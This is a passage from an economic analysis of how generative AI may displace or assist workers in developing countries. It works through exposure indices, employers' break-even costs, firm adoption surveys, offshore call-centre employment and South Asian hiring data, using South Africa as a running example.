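Each f is a curve fitted to the data. When the researchers enter the answers of Ghanaian business professionals, for example, the equation gives a score for that occupation in Ghana. The score is lower if those professionals use computers less and solve fewer new problems than people with the same job title elsewhere. Weighting the new scores by employment gives a corrected national average. After this correction, Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka ranked much lower, while Japan and Singapore ranked higher. Exposure also followed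 national income more closely.

The direction of the correction is convincing, but its size is uncertain. In the World Bank surveys that cover the poorer countries, many people skipped questions, and 38% did not answer those about reading. The researchers therefore used the answers about computer use to predict the other task measures in these countries. They cite checks in which such predictions closely matched people's actual answers. Even so, the correction for poorer countries largely adjusts for computer use. The surveys also covered only towns and date from about 2012 to 2016. More people use computers at work now, so the correction may be too large.

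Lewandowski, Madoń and Park (2025), in *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages*, reached a similar result with a different method. They used American data to estimate how answers to 18 survey questions, on topics such as using email or planning one's own time, predict the abilities behind the Felten scores. They then calculated exposure scores for individual workers in 53 countries from what each person reported doing.

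When every occupation was given its American score, average exposure in the least developed countries was about 0.5 standard deviations below the US average. Using workers' own tasks instead widened the gap to 0.8. Differences in tasks within occupations, such as what accountants do in each country, explained 78% of the variation in average exposure between countries. Differences in the mix of occupations, such as how many accountants each country has, explained 31%, and an overlap between the two subtracted 9%.

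The differences were largest among managers, professionals and technicians. Clerks were the most exposed group at every income level, which suggests that a large task correction would be wrong for them. Lewandowski and colleagues estimate that low- and lower-middle-income countries have 40% of the world's workers but only 17% of the most exposed quarter.

The two studies support each other less than they seem to, because both rely on the same two families of surveys. The Felten scores also date from before ChatGPT and count skill at video games among the abilities of AI, which may be why speed of limb movement has a higher exposure score (0.79) than written comprehension (0.64). South Africa took part in none of the surveys, so Lewandowski and colleagues predict its scores from national statistics such as income per person and internet use.

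### Early disruption from overstated exposure

Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler argue that disruption may reach poor countries before the benefits do, and that standard indices overstate how exposed those countries are. These claims are compatible, since a country where fewer than 3% of workers have automation-prone jobs could lose some of those jobs early without losing many.

But they did not combine the two corrections. They divided workers by internet access using the original scores, and they did not sort occupations into gradients again after adjusting for tasks. So it is unclear how many office workers with internet access in a country like Mali would still count as automation-prone.

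There are reasons to expect either answer. Gradient 4 jobs involve less computer use and more manual work than those in gradient 3, probably because many clerks spend time handling paper documents, which a chatbot cannot do. That would make the threat smaller. But the tasks most often missing in poorer countries are analytical ones, which are the main tasks AI would assist, so the correction may reduce the benefits even more than the threat. Paper files also protect jobs only temporarily, because an employer can digitise the records and automate the work in the same project.

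Early losses would probably be few but fall on unusually good jobs. In most countries with income data, occupations in gradients 3 and 4 are near or above the median income. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler also fear that many such jobs will never be created in poorer countries, which would remove clerical work as a route to better jobs.

### What a count of generative AI leaves out

Employers can automate a good deal of work without generative AI. Payroll programs and ticket machines follow fixed rules, and the automation at Pakistan's central bank also used older technology. In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) tried to cover all such technologies. They used a language model to assess 18,797 tasks from the American O*NET list in each of 124 economies, producing about 2.3 million judgements. Each judgement covered whether existing technology could credibly take over a meaningful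 part of the task under local conditions, by what means, and whether AI was central to the automation.

The share of listed tasks (not of workers) that were exposed ranged from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. Rule-based software accounted for more than half of the exposed tasks in low-income countries and about a quarter in high-income ones. AI played a material part in roughly 35% of exposed tasks in the poorest countries and more than 70% in the richest. In the poorest countries, a count limited to AI would therefore miss nearly two thirds of the tasks that technology could take over.

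A forecast of AI's effect alone should leave out ordinary software, because its effects belong in the baseline. But a forecaster who assumes that the number of clerical jobs would otherwise have stayed constant could blame AI for losses it didn't cause. For example, a bank in Lusaka might cut tellers over the next five years because of a mobile payment system that contains no AI. The distinction between AI and ordinary software is also blurring, since AI makes ordinary software cheaper to write.

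In the Atlas, Garg and colleagues also found that every country had more tasks in which technology would only replace labour than tasks in which it would only assist it. About half of exposed tasks were open to both. By contrast, Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler count twice as many augmentation-prone jobs as automation-prone ones. Much of the conflict arises because the Atlas counts tasks and the ILO–NASK index counts jobs. If AI can replace a shop assistant in checking stock but not in serving customers, the Atlas records a task open to replacement, while the index records a job open to assistance. An employer might still decide to employ fewer shop assistants in that case.

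On the size of exposure, however, the Atlas supports the task corrections. In low-income countries, 43.2% of the judgements changed from exposed to unexposed when the model rated tasks under local conditions instead of American ones, compared with 6.7% in high-income countries. The main doubt is how accurately a language model can judge office routines in South Sudan, since far less has been written about that country than about the United States.

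The Atlas scores already allow for local obstacles such as missing infrastructure and scarce capital, so a forecaster who also applied a low adoption rate for the same reasons would count those obstacles twice. Because the ILO–NASK scores describe only what is technically possible, they fit better with a separate estimate of adoption.

### Why indices agree and can still be wrong

Exposure indices tend to rank occupations in a similar order. For American occupations, Lewandowski and colleagues found that their measure had a correlation of 0.91 with the Felten scores and 0.92 with an index of exposure to language models (1 would be perfect agreement). The two older indices had a correlation of 0.95 with each other.

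Much of this agreement is easy to achieve, because the rankings mostly reflect the contrast between desk work and manual work. Any sensible index will put accountants above roofers. Many indices also start from the same American task lists, and several use language models trained on much the same text. In the ILO–NASK project, the scores from the two models used as arbiters correlated at 0.96, but both models had first been given the same pair of human scores for each task.

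A correlation also ignores the level of the scores. Suppose a second index gave every task half its ILO–NASK score. The two would correlate perfectly, but the score for office clerks would fall from 0.60 to 0.30 and the supermarket company would have no exposed jobs instead of 70. Indices can therefore agree on the ranking even though a review of twelve of them, cited by Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, found that their estimates of automation risk vary widely. For the same reason, indices built on American tasks can agree with one another and still all be too high for Ghana.

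A better test is to compare the scores with evidence from outside the indices. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) compared its task-based scores with British workers' reports of using AI in 2023 and 2024, and found that they predicted use better than several older indices. Garg and colleagues checked whether their country-specific scores improved predictions for countries left out of the calculation. The scores improved predictions of the technology that firms use in 11 of 12 countries, and of firms' reported use of AI in 19 of 23 countries in European data. Garg and colleagues also compared the scores with use of Anthropic's Claude models in 95 countries. The link was very weak for single tasks, at about 0.02 on a standardised scale, and around 0.2 for broader kinds of work.

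These results give some reason to trust the scores for broad groups of tasks, but much less reason to trust the score for a single task. They are also of little use for forecasting job losses, because the people who use AI at work may be those whose jobs it improves.

### Exposure in the running example

South Africa is not among the 135 countries in *Disruption without Dividend?*, so the running example uses the averages for upper-middle-income countries, the group South Africa belongs to. In that group, 10% of working women and 6% of working men, or about 8% of all workers, have automation-prone jobs. The ILO's 2025 estimates put total exposure in these countries at 25% of employment, which leaves 17% for augmentation-prone jobs. Of the 396 people in work in the running example, 32 would therefore have automation-prone jobs and 67 would have augmentation-prone ones.

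The task correction requires an assumption, because no study has sorted South African occupations into gradients using the tasks South Africans actually do. In the least developed countries, Lewandowski and colleagues found that accounting for workers' own tasks lowered average exposure by a further 0.3 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve with 25% of jobs above the cut-off, shifting the curve down by that amount would leave about 16.5% above it, a reduction of a third. South Africa is richer than those countries, so the running example uses a smaller reduction of a quarter.

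| Jobs per 1,000 adults | Before task correction | After task correction |
|---|---|---|
| Automation-prone | 32 | 24 |
| Augmentation-prone | 67 | 50 |
| Minimal or no exposure | 297 | 322 |
| All jobs | 396 | 396 |

Applying the same cut to every occupation probably removes too many clerks and too few professionals. A forecaster with South African job counts by detailed occupation could use a different cut for each group. Until then, a reasonable range for automation-prone jobs is from 16, if the right cut is a half, to 32, if no cut is needed.

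Most of the 24 jobs are probably among the 268 formal ones, since unregistered businesses employ few clerks or analysts. The table leaves out the 604 adults without work, but some of the 24 are entry-level office jobs that the 89 new entrants might have hoped to get when the current holders left.

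## Estimating how fast local employers will adopt AI

The 24 automation-prone jobs in the running example are at risk only if employers use AI to do the work. At wages in Nairobi or Johannesburg, keeping the clerks might be cheaper. That depends on the price of AI and on several other costs that are easier to overlook.

### The break-even rule

An employer saves money by using AI for a task when:

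F/N + a + wr + e < wh

Here w is the hourly cost of a clerk, h is the hours the task takes by hand, and r is the hours a clerk spends checking and correcting the AI's version. The AI's cost per task is a, and e is the expected cost of any extra mistakes. F covers one-off costs, such as connecting the software to company records, training and redundancy pay, which the employer spreads over N tasks. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) gives a more general version that also adjusts for risk and includes a fixed cost for each deployment.

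Suppose a clerk takes 30 minutes to process an insurance claim by hand and 10 minutes to check one that AI has processed. The employer then saves 20 minutes of wages per claim, but must pay for the AI, and the price depends on the model. On the main benchmark run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, an average task costs $0.14 with Meta's Muse Ember and $6.95 with its larger Muse Wonder (*Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, 2026). Both models score about 68% on a test of business automation. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) recommends Ember for routing, extracting information and reading long documents, which are a large part of a claims clerk's day.

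| Per claim | United States | South Africa | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's hourly cost (assumed) | $26 | $6 | $3 |
| Wages saved | $8.67 | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| Gain or loss with Muse Wonder | +$1.72 | −$4.95 | −$5.95 |
| Gain with Muse Ember | $8.53 | $1.86 | $0.86 |

The hourly costs are assumed round numbers, not official wages. The American cost is a $20 wage multiplied by 1.3, the multiplier *AlphaEval* (2026) uses to cover benefits. The Kenyan cost is a little above the $2 that *AgentSynth* (2025) gives as the low end for some low-income countries.

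If Muse Wonder were the only choice, low wages would protect the South African and Kenyan clerks, but with Muse Ember all three employers save money. Excluding the costs of set-up and mistakes, AI breaks even at an hourly labour cost of a ÷ (h − r). This is about $21 for Wonder and 42 cents for Ember, and nearly all office workers cost more than 42 cents an hour.

The real price could be even lower, because insurance claims differ from benchmark tasks. Ember costs $0.10 per million tokens (short pieces of text) it reads and $0.50 per million it writes. Reading 50,000 tokens of claim documents once and writing 5,000 tokens would cost less than a cent.

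### Where low wages still protect jobs

Set-up costs can still make AI too expensive for a small office. If set-up costs $40,000 in each country and the employer wants to recover it within a year, an American office needs to process about 4,700 claims a year, a South African one 21,500 and a Kenyan one 46,500. A clerk working by hand processes about 3,500 a year. The employer would therefore recover the cost in time in an American office with at least two claims clerks, a South African office with at least seven or a Kenyan office with at least 14. An insurer with 100 clerks would recover it in about three weeks in Johannesburg and seven in Nairobi, so low wages would not protect its staff. Low wages would also do little to protect jobs at small firms that can buy a ready-made service with almost no set-up.

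Mistakes can matter more than the price of the model. If AI makes one extra error in every 50 claims and each error costs $50, the expected cost is $1 per claim. That eliminates the Kenyan saving and takes more than half of the South African one, but only about an eighth of the American one. Kenyan claims are probably smaller, which would reduce the effect. Local clerks check the AI's work at local wages, so checking reduces the saving by the same proportion everywhere. If checking takes as long as doing the work, AI saves no labour at any wage. *UpBench* (2025) models the choice between AI and people and finds that AI alone gives the best value on cheap tasks, AI with human review on more valuable ones, and people alone where a task needs full reliability.

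Wages mattered more when AI was more expensive. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), people charged an average of $24.79 per task, while AI agents cost $0.94 or $2.39, depending on the model. If people had charged a tenth as much, the more expensive agent would have saved only nine cents per task, not counting the cost of checking its work.

Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, argues that agents can generally either do a task more cheaply than people or cannot do it at all. If so, lower wages would change an employer's decision for only a few tasks. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) similarly found that businesses paying for Claude models by the token used them more for expensive tasks than for cheap ones, which suggests that price had little influence on what they automated. But these businesses had already decided to pay for AI, so their usage is weak evidence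 about a Kenyan firm that has not.

### What firms in seven countries were using

The World Bank's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of about 4,200 firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Thailand and the United States. Samples ranged from 358 firms in Jordan to 1,355 in India. All the firms came from the Bank's standard business survey and were formal businesses with at least five workers, in manufacturing, construction or services. The survey did not cover South Africa.

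In India, interviewers spoke by telephone in March and April 2026 to about one in eight of the firms from the earlier survey (World Bank 2026). Statisticians reweighted the answers to represent the original population of firms, but this may not fully correct for managers interested in AI being more willing to take part. The survey also left out banks, insurers and call centres, which employ many clerks.

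| Share of firms using AI in 2026 | Chatbots, US | Chatbots, six developing countries | Agents or process automation, US | Agents or process automation, six developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | 34% | 20% | 24% | 10% |
| 5–19 workers | 24% | 17% | 14% | 8% |
| 20 or more workers | 51% | 27% | 42% | 14% |

The columns on agents and process automation matter more for job losses than the chatbot column, because a firm counts as a chatbot user even if one manager occasionally drafts a letter with ChatGPT. Small firms in the six countries were not far behind small American ones, but among firms with 20 or more workers, the gap in automation was 28 percentage points. The break-even rule predicts that larger firms will adopt first, because they can spread set-up costs over more work, but it does not explain why so few larger firms in the developing countries have adopted.

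Wages do not explain differences in adoption well. Firms in Kenya and Nigeria reported adoption rates similar to those of American firms, while firms in India, Jordan, Mexico and Thailand reported lower rates. Mexico therefore trails Kenya despite having higher wages. Management seems to matter more. In the six developing countries, firms with above-median management practices were about 17 percentage points more likely to use AI than other firms in the same country and sector. Firms that had not adopted AI mainly cited a lack of knowledge and high costs. Poor record-keeping did not always prevent simple uses, since 21% of Nigerian firms that kept mostly handwritten records used some form of AI.

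Adoption rates also depend heavily on who is asked and how. The US Census Bureau put AI use at 17% to 20% of American businesses between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* reports that, in a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia at about the same time, 69% of firms used AI, but the effects on employment were still small. A forecaster should therefore compare countries only within a single survey and not treat an adoption rate as a rate of job loss.

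### Why the gap in use exceeds the gap in exposure

Formal firms with five or more workers employ only a minority of people in most poor countries. The gap in AI use between rich and poor countries is much larger among the general public than among these firms. By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income ones. Internet users in high-income countries were about 36 times as likely to use it as those in low-income countries, although exposure was only about three times as high.

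The World Bank attributes the remaining twelvefold difference to firms and people being less ready to use AI productively. Missing internet connections cannot explain it, because the figures already leave out people who are offline. A Malian bookkeeper with a phone may still lack a computer at work, digital accounts to analyse, a chatbot that handles her language well, or anyone who can show her what to ask. The effects of such obstacles multiply, so four that each stopped half of the remaining people would leave only one in 16.

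The exact size of the gap is uncertain. The estimates come from website traffic and count internet addresses, so they can count someone with a phone and a laptop twice, which happens more often in rich countries. They also miss much of China's AI use. *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2025) found that several Chinese tools drew more than 90% of their traffic from within China. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption 2025*, which uses a different measure and broader groups of countries, found that 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North used AI in late 2025, against 14.1% in the Global South, a less than twofold gap.

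Most AI users in poorer countries are also not the workers whose jobs AI might replace. In the World Bank's *From predictions to practice*, computing professionals account for 48% of Claude use in middle-income countries and teachers for another 24%. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) likewise finds that a small group of professionals generates virtually all the value of AI use in developing economies.

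This does not mean that clerks' jobs are safe, because figures on AI use leave out clerks whom an employer has replaced with software. Counts of individual users are therefore better evidence of augmentation than of displacement. The survey of formal firms, despite its gaps, is a better starting point for estimating displacement in South Africa.

### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

Owners of small businesses can get a chatbot's advice almost free, so the break-even rule suggests that many of them should use it. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such advice helped entrepreneurs in Kenya. The experiment recruited 640 of them and gave a randomly chosen group access to a business assistant built on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

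The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no clear average effect on revenue or profit. Businesses that had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those that had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. If the two groups were the same size, the average gain would be about 2.5%, probably too small for an experiment of this size to detect.

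Strong and weak owners differed in which advice they carried out, though they seemed to ask similar questions and get similar advice. According to the World Bank, weaker owners were more likely to follow generic suggestions that did not suit their business. Cutting prices or advertising more, for example, could help a busy hairdresser but ruin one who barely covers her rent. The World Bank also says that stronger owners got more tailored advice from the chatbot, which fits poorly with the finding that the advice itself was similar.

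Newer models give better advice than GPT-4 did, and they may be better at asking about a business before recommending anything. But owners still have to judge which suggestions to act on, and inexperienced owners may be no better at that than before. AI may therefore not raise the earnings of every shopkeeper and stallholder who uses it. Some of the stronger businesses' gains may also come from taking customers from weaker ones. The experiment measured revenue and profit, so it does not show whether successful owners hired anyone.

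### Local displacement in the running example

The forecast for 2031 multiplies four numbers:

Jobs displaced = automation-prone jobs × adoption × labour saved × (1 − offset)

The task-corrected estimate is 24 automation-prone jobs, with a range from 16 to 32. The calculation assumes that all 24 serve local customers. Where customers are abroad, their decisions matter too, and a forecaster must avoid counting the same jobs twice.

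**The adoption estimate is 50%**, meaning that half of the 24 jobs are in workplaces that use AI to automate the work. There is no South African figure, so the estimate starts from the 14% of larger firms in the six developing countries that already use agents or process automation. New technologies tend to spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. A simple way to model this is to assume that the odds of adoption grow at a steady rate. The odds at 14% are 14 to 86, and if they double every two years, adoption reaches 48% after five years. Doubling every four years gives 28%, and doubling every year gives 84%, so the range is 25% to 80%.

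The World Bank's main scenario provides a rough check, with the share of people using AI in low- and middle-income countries rising more than tenfold in a decade. At a constant growth rate, the share would rise a little over threefold in five years, which would take 14% to about 44%.

**The estimate for labour saved is 40%**, with a range of 15% to 70%. In experiments that the World Bank lists, AI saved 12% of the time office workers spent on email and 40% of the time people spent on simple writing tasks. It also raised the output of customer support staff by 15%, so an employer could serve the same customers with 13% fewer staff. The experiments used much weaker models than those of 2026, so savings on these tasks could now be larger. But they measured single tasks, and a clerk's job also includes interruptions, meetings and chasing missing documents.

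The running example assumes an **offset**, the share of lost jobs that lower prices and new tasks bring back, of 25%. This is lower than the 45% at the invented Johannesburg insurer because many South Africans have little money to spend on additional services. The range is 0% to 50%.

The result is 24 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.75 = 3.6 jobs per 1,000 adults, or about 150,000 jobs in South Africa at its 2026 population. Almost all would be formal. The example assumes no net change in the 50 augmentation-prone jobs, because the Kenyan experiment found no clear average effect even on revenue.

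| Assumption changed, others held constant | Range | Jobs displaced per 1,000 adults |
|---|---|---|
| Automation-prone jobs | 16 to 32 | 2.4 to 4.8 |
| Adoption | 25% to 80% | 1.8 to 5.8 |
| Labour saved | 15% to 70% | 1.4 to 6.3 |
| Offset | 50% to 0% | 2.4 to 4.8 |

The result depends most on the share of labour saved, and then on adoption. The two are likely to rise together, because as AI improves, it saves more time and more employers use it. About 10 jobs would disappear if both were at the top of their ranges, and fewer than one if both were at the bottom.

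Employment could also grow. Firms in the seven-country survey expected AI to increase their own workforces by an average of 6% or 7% within three years, which would require an offset of more than 100%. Managers are probably too optimistic, and they cannot all be right if they expect to grow by taking customers from one another. But nobody has measured the offset in an economy with mass unemployment, so the 25% offset is the least well-supported of the four assumptions.

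The labour saved would be much easier to measure. A researcher could time the work in a few dozen South African offices before and after they start using AI software. This would probably narrow the forecast more than another survey of which firms use chatbots.

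## Adding jobs that serve foreign customers

The estimate of 3.6 lost jobs assumed that South African employers decide how quickly to adopt AI. That assumption is wrong for a call-centre agent in Cape Town who answers questions for a British energy company. If the energy company puts a good chatbot on its website, her employer will receive fewer calls, and she could lose her job even if her employer uses no AI.

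Her work is an offshore service, as are back-office processing and software work for customers in another country. *Co-worker, Coach, or Competitor?* (Bjurman Bergman and Wang, 2025), a World Bank study of service exporters in the Philippines and Uzbekistan, reports that about two thirds of developing countries' exports of digitally delivered services go to high-income countries. About 75% of the Philippine industry's clients are American, according to Manila Bulletin's *AI threatens call center jobs despite Philippines global success* (2025). The World Bank's seven-country survey found that American firms use AI more than Indian firms do.

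Low wages don't protect these jobs much either. According to Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore workers*, Philippine call-centre pay starts at about $243 a month, compared with an American average of about $2,866. At 170 hours a month, that starting pay is about $1.40 an hour, more than three times the 42 cents at which Meta's cheapest model broke even. Set-up costs also aren't a major obstacle to automation, because a large American bank can spread them over millions of queries from several countries.

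### How employment can grow while each query needs less labour

The number of offshore jobs in a country depends on three quantities:

Jobs = D × s × L

D is the demand for the service, such as the number of customer queries in a year. The offshore share, s, is the proportion of those queries that companies send to the country. L is the average labour needed there per query sent, including any queries that software answers alone.

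Suppose foreign companies receive 100 million queries a year and send 40% of them to one country, where an agent can handle 10,000 a year. The country then has 4,000 agents. If AI reduces the labour per query by 30%, the effect on employment depends on how the total number of queries and the country's share of them change.

| | Queries (D) | Offshore share (s) | Agents per 10,000 queries (L) | Jobs |
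|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 million | 40% | 1.0 | 4,000 |
| Demand and share unchanged | 100 million | 40% | 0.7 | 2,800 |
| Demand grows | 125 million | 40% | 0.7 | 3,500 |
| Demand and share both grow | 125 million | 50% | 0.7 | 4,375 |

In the last row, employment grows by 9% even though each query needs 30% less labour. To keep employment steady, D × s has to grow by 43% after a 30% labour saving, or to five times its original level after an 80% saving.

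Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment company Apollo, thinks demand will grow enough. According to Rogelberg, he draws a comparison with coal in the nineteenth century, when more efficient steam engines made steam power cheaper and people burned more coal as a result, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. The comparison works for some services. A company that could not afford to offer support in Portuguese may start doing so, or open a chat line for customers who previously had only an email address. But cheaper support doesn't make people lose their bank cards more often, so demand for routine support probably has less room to grow than demand for steam power did.

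AI could move the offshore share in either direction. An American company might replace a contract in Manila with software run at home, which would bring back the activity but few of the jobs. Software that softens accents or translates speech might let agents in Manila take calls that the company used to keep in the United States. Politics also affects the share. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), by the Philippine economist J.C. Punongbayan, mentions a bipartisan bill in Congress to keep call centres in America and similar proposals from the US telecommunications regulator. Clients may postpone expansion abroad before any such rule takes effect, and a forecaster could mistake the delay for an effect of AI.

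### A global decline and a Philippine increase

Global call-centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce-data company Revelio Labs. In Revelio's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, headcount was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight, and the most recent year-on-year fall was the steepest.

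The Philippine industry association, by contrast, reported that contact centres and related business processing added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing employment to 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times.

| | Revelio Labs | Philippine industry association |
|---|---|---|
| Place | World | Philippines |
| Jobs | Call centres | Contact centres and other business processing |
| Period | December 2023 to 2026 | Calendar year 2025 |
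| Change | −5.3% | About +3.7% |

Both can be right, because total employment can fall while Philippine employment rises. Suppose the United States has 1,000 call-centre agents and the Philippines has 500. If American employment falls by 12% and Philippine employment rises by 8%, the total falls from 1,500 to 1,420, which is also a drop of 5.3%. Revelio found that the decline began in high-income countries, which is consistent with this explanation.

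Revelio Labs also found that call-centre employment in middle-income countries has stalled or declined since the launch of ChatGPT, while other office work in those countries has kept growing. Before then, the two had moved together. A weak economy would have slowed both, so this comparison is better evidence about AI than the global total. The Philippines may be an exception to this pattern, or the association's wider definition may hide a weaker trend in the country's call centres.

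Definitions differ even between reports about the Philippines. Rogelberg's article reports that call-centre employment there nearly doubled to 2 million between 2016 and 2025, but that figure seems to cover the whole industry, including software and other services. Contact centres provided 89% of the industry's jobs and 83% of its revenue in 2024, according to AMRO, which monitors East Asian economies.

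Slok also points out that unemployment has fallen since 2021 in both the Philippines and India. This is weak evidence, because 2021 was a pandemic year. The outsourcing industry also employs only about 4% of Filipino workers, so it could lose a tenth of its jobs without much visible effect on the national unemployment rate.

How well the Philippine industry is doing also depends on the baseline. It had about 1.9 million workers in 2025. Its best-case target is now 2.14 million, which is 240,000 more than in 2025 but 360,000 fewer than its original target of 2.5 million by 2028. Punongbayan thinks the cut partly corrected an unrealistic plan, since the old target required growth of 9.6% a year. He also notes that an industry can grow while AI displaces some of its workers, and that it might have grown faster without AI.

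### Job advertisements in South Asia

The World Bank has looked for AI's effect in millions of online job advertisements from South Asia. In the World Bank's *South Asia Development Update* (2025), researchers compared occupations before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In simplified form, they estimated:

log(advertisements) = occupation effect + month effect + β × (exposure × after ChatGPT) + error

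The occupation effect removes lasting differences between occupations, such as programmer jobs always being advertised more than proofreader jobs. The month effect removes changes that affect every occupation equally. The coefficient β then measures whether advertisements fell more after November 2022 in occupations more exposed to AI.

Job advertisements fell, but only where AI was likely to replace workers rather than assist them. Monthly advertisements for the white-collar occupations most exposed to AI and most replaceable by it fell by around 20%, according to the summary in ISLE's *World Bank Panel on Artificial Intelligence for Development*. Demand for call-centre agents fell by 24% relative to demand for machine operators. Advertisements for lawyers, teachers and architects, whose work is also highly exposed but harder to hand over to AI, followed a similar trend to those for less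 exposed jobs.

These falls are relative. Advertisements for the most exposed and replaceable occupations still grew by 41% on average, compared with 96% for the least exposed. Some of the 20% may also be unrelated to AI. Technology companies around the world had hired heavily during the pandemic and were cutting back by late 2022, when interest rates were rising, and the month effect cannot remove a shock that hit programmers harder than electricians.

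A second study, in the World Bank's *South Asia Economic Update* (April 2026), followed firms instead of occupations. It matched about 25 million job advertisements from 437,300 firms to records of which companies buy from which. After ChatGPT's release, advertisements fell by an extra 1.5% on average at a firm three quarters of the way up the ranking of AI exposure, compared with a firm a quarter of the way up. This extra fall was 3.2% among local branches of foreign multinationals, 1.5% among suppliers to foreign companies and 1.1% among purely local firms.

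The gap between 20% and 1.5% is smaller than it looks. A firm hires for many occupations, so firms differ less in average exposure than occupations do. Exposed firms also shifted their hiring towards roles that AI complements. If a company drops 20 advertisements for call-centre agents and adds 18 for account managers, the occupation study records a large fall and the firm study a small one.

The most relevant result for a forecast comes from a study of 1,824 South Asian suppliers with foreign customers. Suppliers whose customers were more exposed to AI reduced hiring by 10%, holding the suppliers' own exposure constant. The reduction was 12% among suppliers whose own work AI could easily replace, and the study found no effect among the rest. Suppliers with more exposed customers did not recruit more people with AI skills, so the change probably came from the customers, as with the Cape Town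 agent.

This reading does not easily explain why the effect was about as large for manufacturers as for service firms, since a chatbot cannot replace a shipment of car parts. Customers in exposed industries such as technology and finance may have been buying less after 2022 for other reasons.

The World Bank's *South Asia Economic Update, October 2026* (2026) found that business links between South Asian suppliers and American customers had grown faster where both sides were in AI-exposed sectors, and concluded that AI was creating new demand. This is compatible with weaker hiring. In the identity, more customers raise D × s, but suppliers still need fewer recruits if L falls faster. *Jobs, AI, and Trade* (Ohnsorge, 2026) describes a surge in India's exports of outsourced services alongside a hiring slowdown, which fits this explanation. But export revenue can also rise because firms sell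 more expensive work, so it is only a rough guide to how much work they do.

### Missing jobs at Indian IT firms

Indian IT companies write and maintain software for foreign businesses, and they have been one of the country's main employers of new engineering graduates. *The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock* compares firms in this industry by their exposure to AI. Annual net hiring (recruits minus leavers) fell from 8.3% of staff to 3.1% at highly exposed firms. It stayed near 7.7% at firms doing engineering research and development, which were less exposed.

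This slowdown can have a large effect even without layoffs. A firm with 1,000 staff will have about 1,490 after five years if it grows by 8.3% a year, but about 1,165 if it grows by 3.1%. That is 325 fewer jobs, although headcount rises every year in both cases. The estimate is uncertain, partly because the 8.3% may reflect the pandemic boom. The effect was also statistically significant only among firms with better data.

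The evidence from earlier forms of AI is mixed. The same study found no comparable effect from a wave of machine learning that began in 2016. But Ideas for India's *AI and services led growth* reports that Indian service establishments that advertised more AI jobs during the 2010s later advertised fewer jobs overall, especially in higher-skilled occupations.

The Next Web's *In India, AI is creating more jobs than it destroys, Nomura finds* reports that the Japanese bank Nomura counted 83,100 AI-related hires in India since 2022, against 31,921 people who were laid off or left. The count leaves out people whom firms never hired, who would account for most of the effect if the slowdown described above is real. The new jobs also went mostly to IT graduates, while those who lost jobs were mostly support staff whom chatbots replaced.

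### Why helping beginners does not mean hiring them

The best-known evidence on AI in customer support comes from a study by the economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond. A company gave its agents, most of whom worked in the Philippines, an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains that the researchers used the assistant's phased rollout to estimate its effect. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more issues per hour. According to the summary in *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), the gains were much larger for beginners and small or negligible for highly experienced staff.

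The beginners' gains probably came from suggestions that reflected what the best agents already did. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba in which an AI tool also shortened chats and made customers more satisfied. There was no detectable fall in the number of customers who had to come back for more help, and the tool sometimes disrupted the work of top performers.

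Employers may not hire more beginners even if an AI assistant makes them productive sooner. In the World Bank's first study of advertisements, entry-level jobs as exposed to AI as a software developer's grew 21% more slowly than those as exposed as an electrician's, while senior jobs showed no such gap. Nomura (2026) cites a survey of 651 Indian IT firms in which 55% reported a decline in entry-level hiring and only 14% a decline in senior hiring. Exporters whom Bjurman Bergman and Wang interviewed described displacement as modest, but it mainly affected junior and lower-skilled workers.

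The most likely explanation is that an assistant helps a beginner answer simple questions, while a chatbot answers them without her. Chatbots have also improved a great deal since the study. LIRNEasia (2026), an Asian policy research organisation, cites an estimate that the share of a customer service worker's tasks within AI's reach rose from about 50% in late 2022 to about 80% two years later. The 15% gain is therefore a reasonable estimate for agents who keep their jobs, but a poor guide to how many agents an employer will need in 2031.

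Replacing customer service workers with AI has had setbacks. *A Key Moment for a Growing Sector* (2026) reports that in 2024 the payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in a month, the work of 700 full-time employees. That is about 150 conversations per employee per working day, so most must have been short and simple. In 2025 Klarna's chief executive admitted that focusing on cost had lowered the quality of service, and the company resumed hiring people. Beginners may gain little from such a reversal if the work that returns is mostly difficult cases.

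A forecast should treat entry-level hiring separately from total headcount. The number of people an employer hires each year equals the number who leave plus the change in headcount. Suppose a call centre has 1,000 agents, 300 leave each year, and headcount is growing by 4% a year. It hires 340 people, of whom 272 (80%) are beginners. If chatbots then take over the simple calls and the share of beginners among new hires falls to 50%, it hires only 170. Entry-level hiring has fallen by more than a third, although headcount is still growing by 4%.

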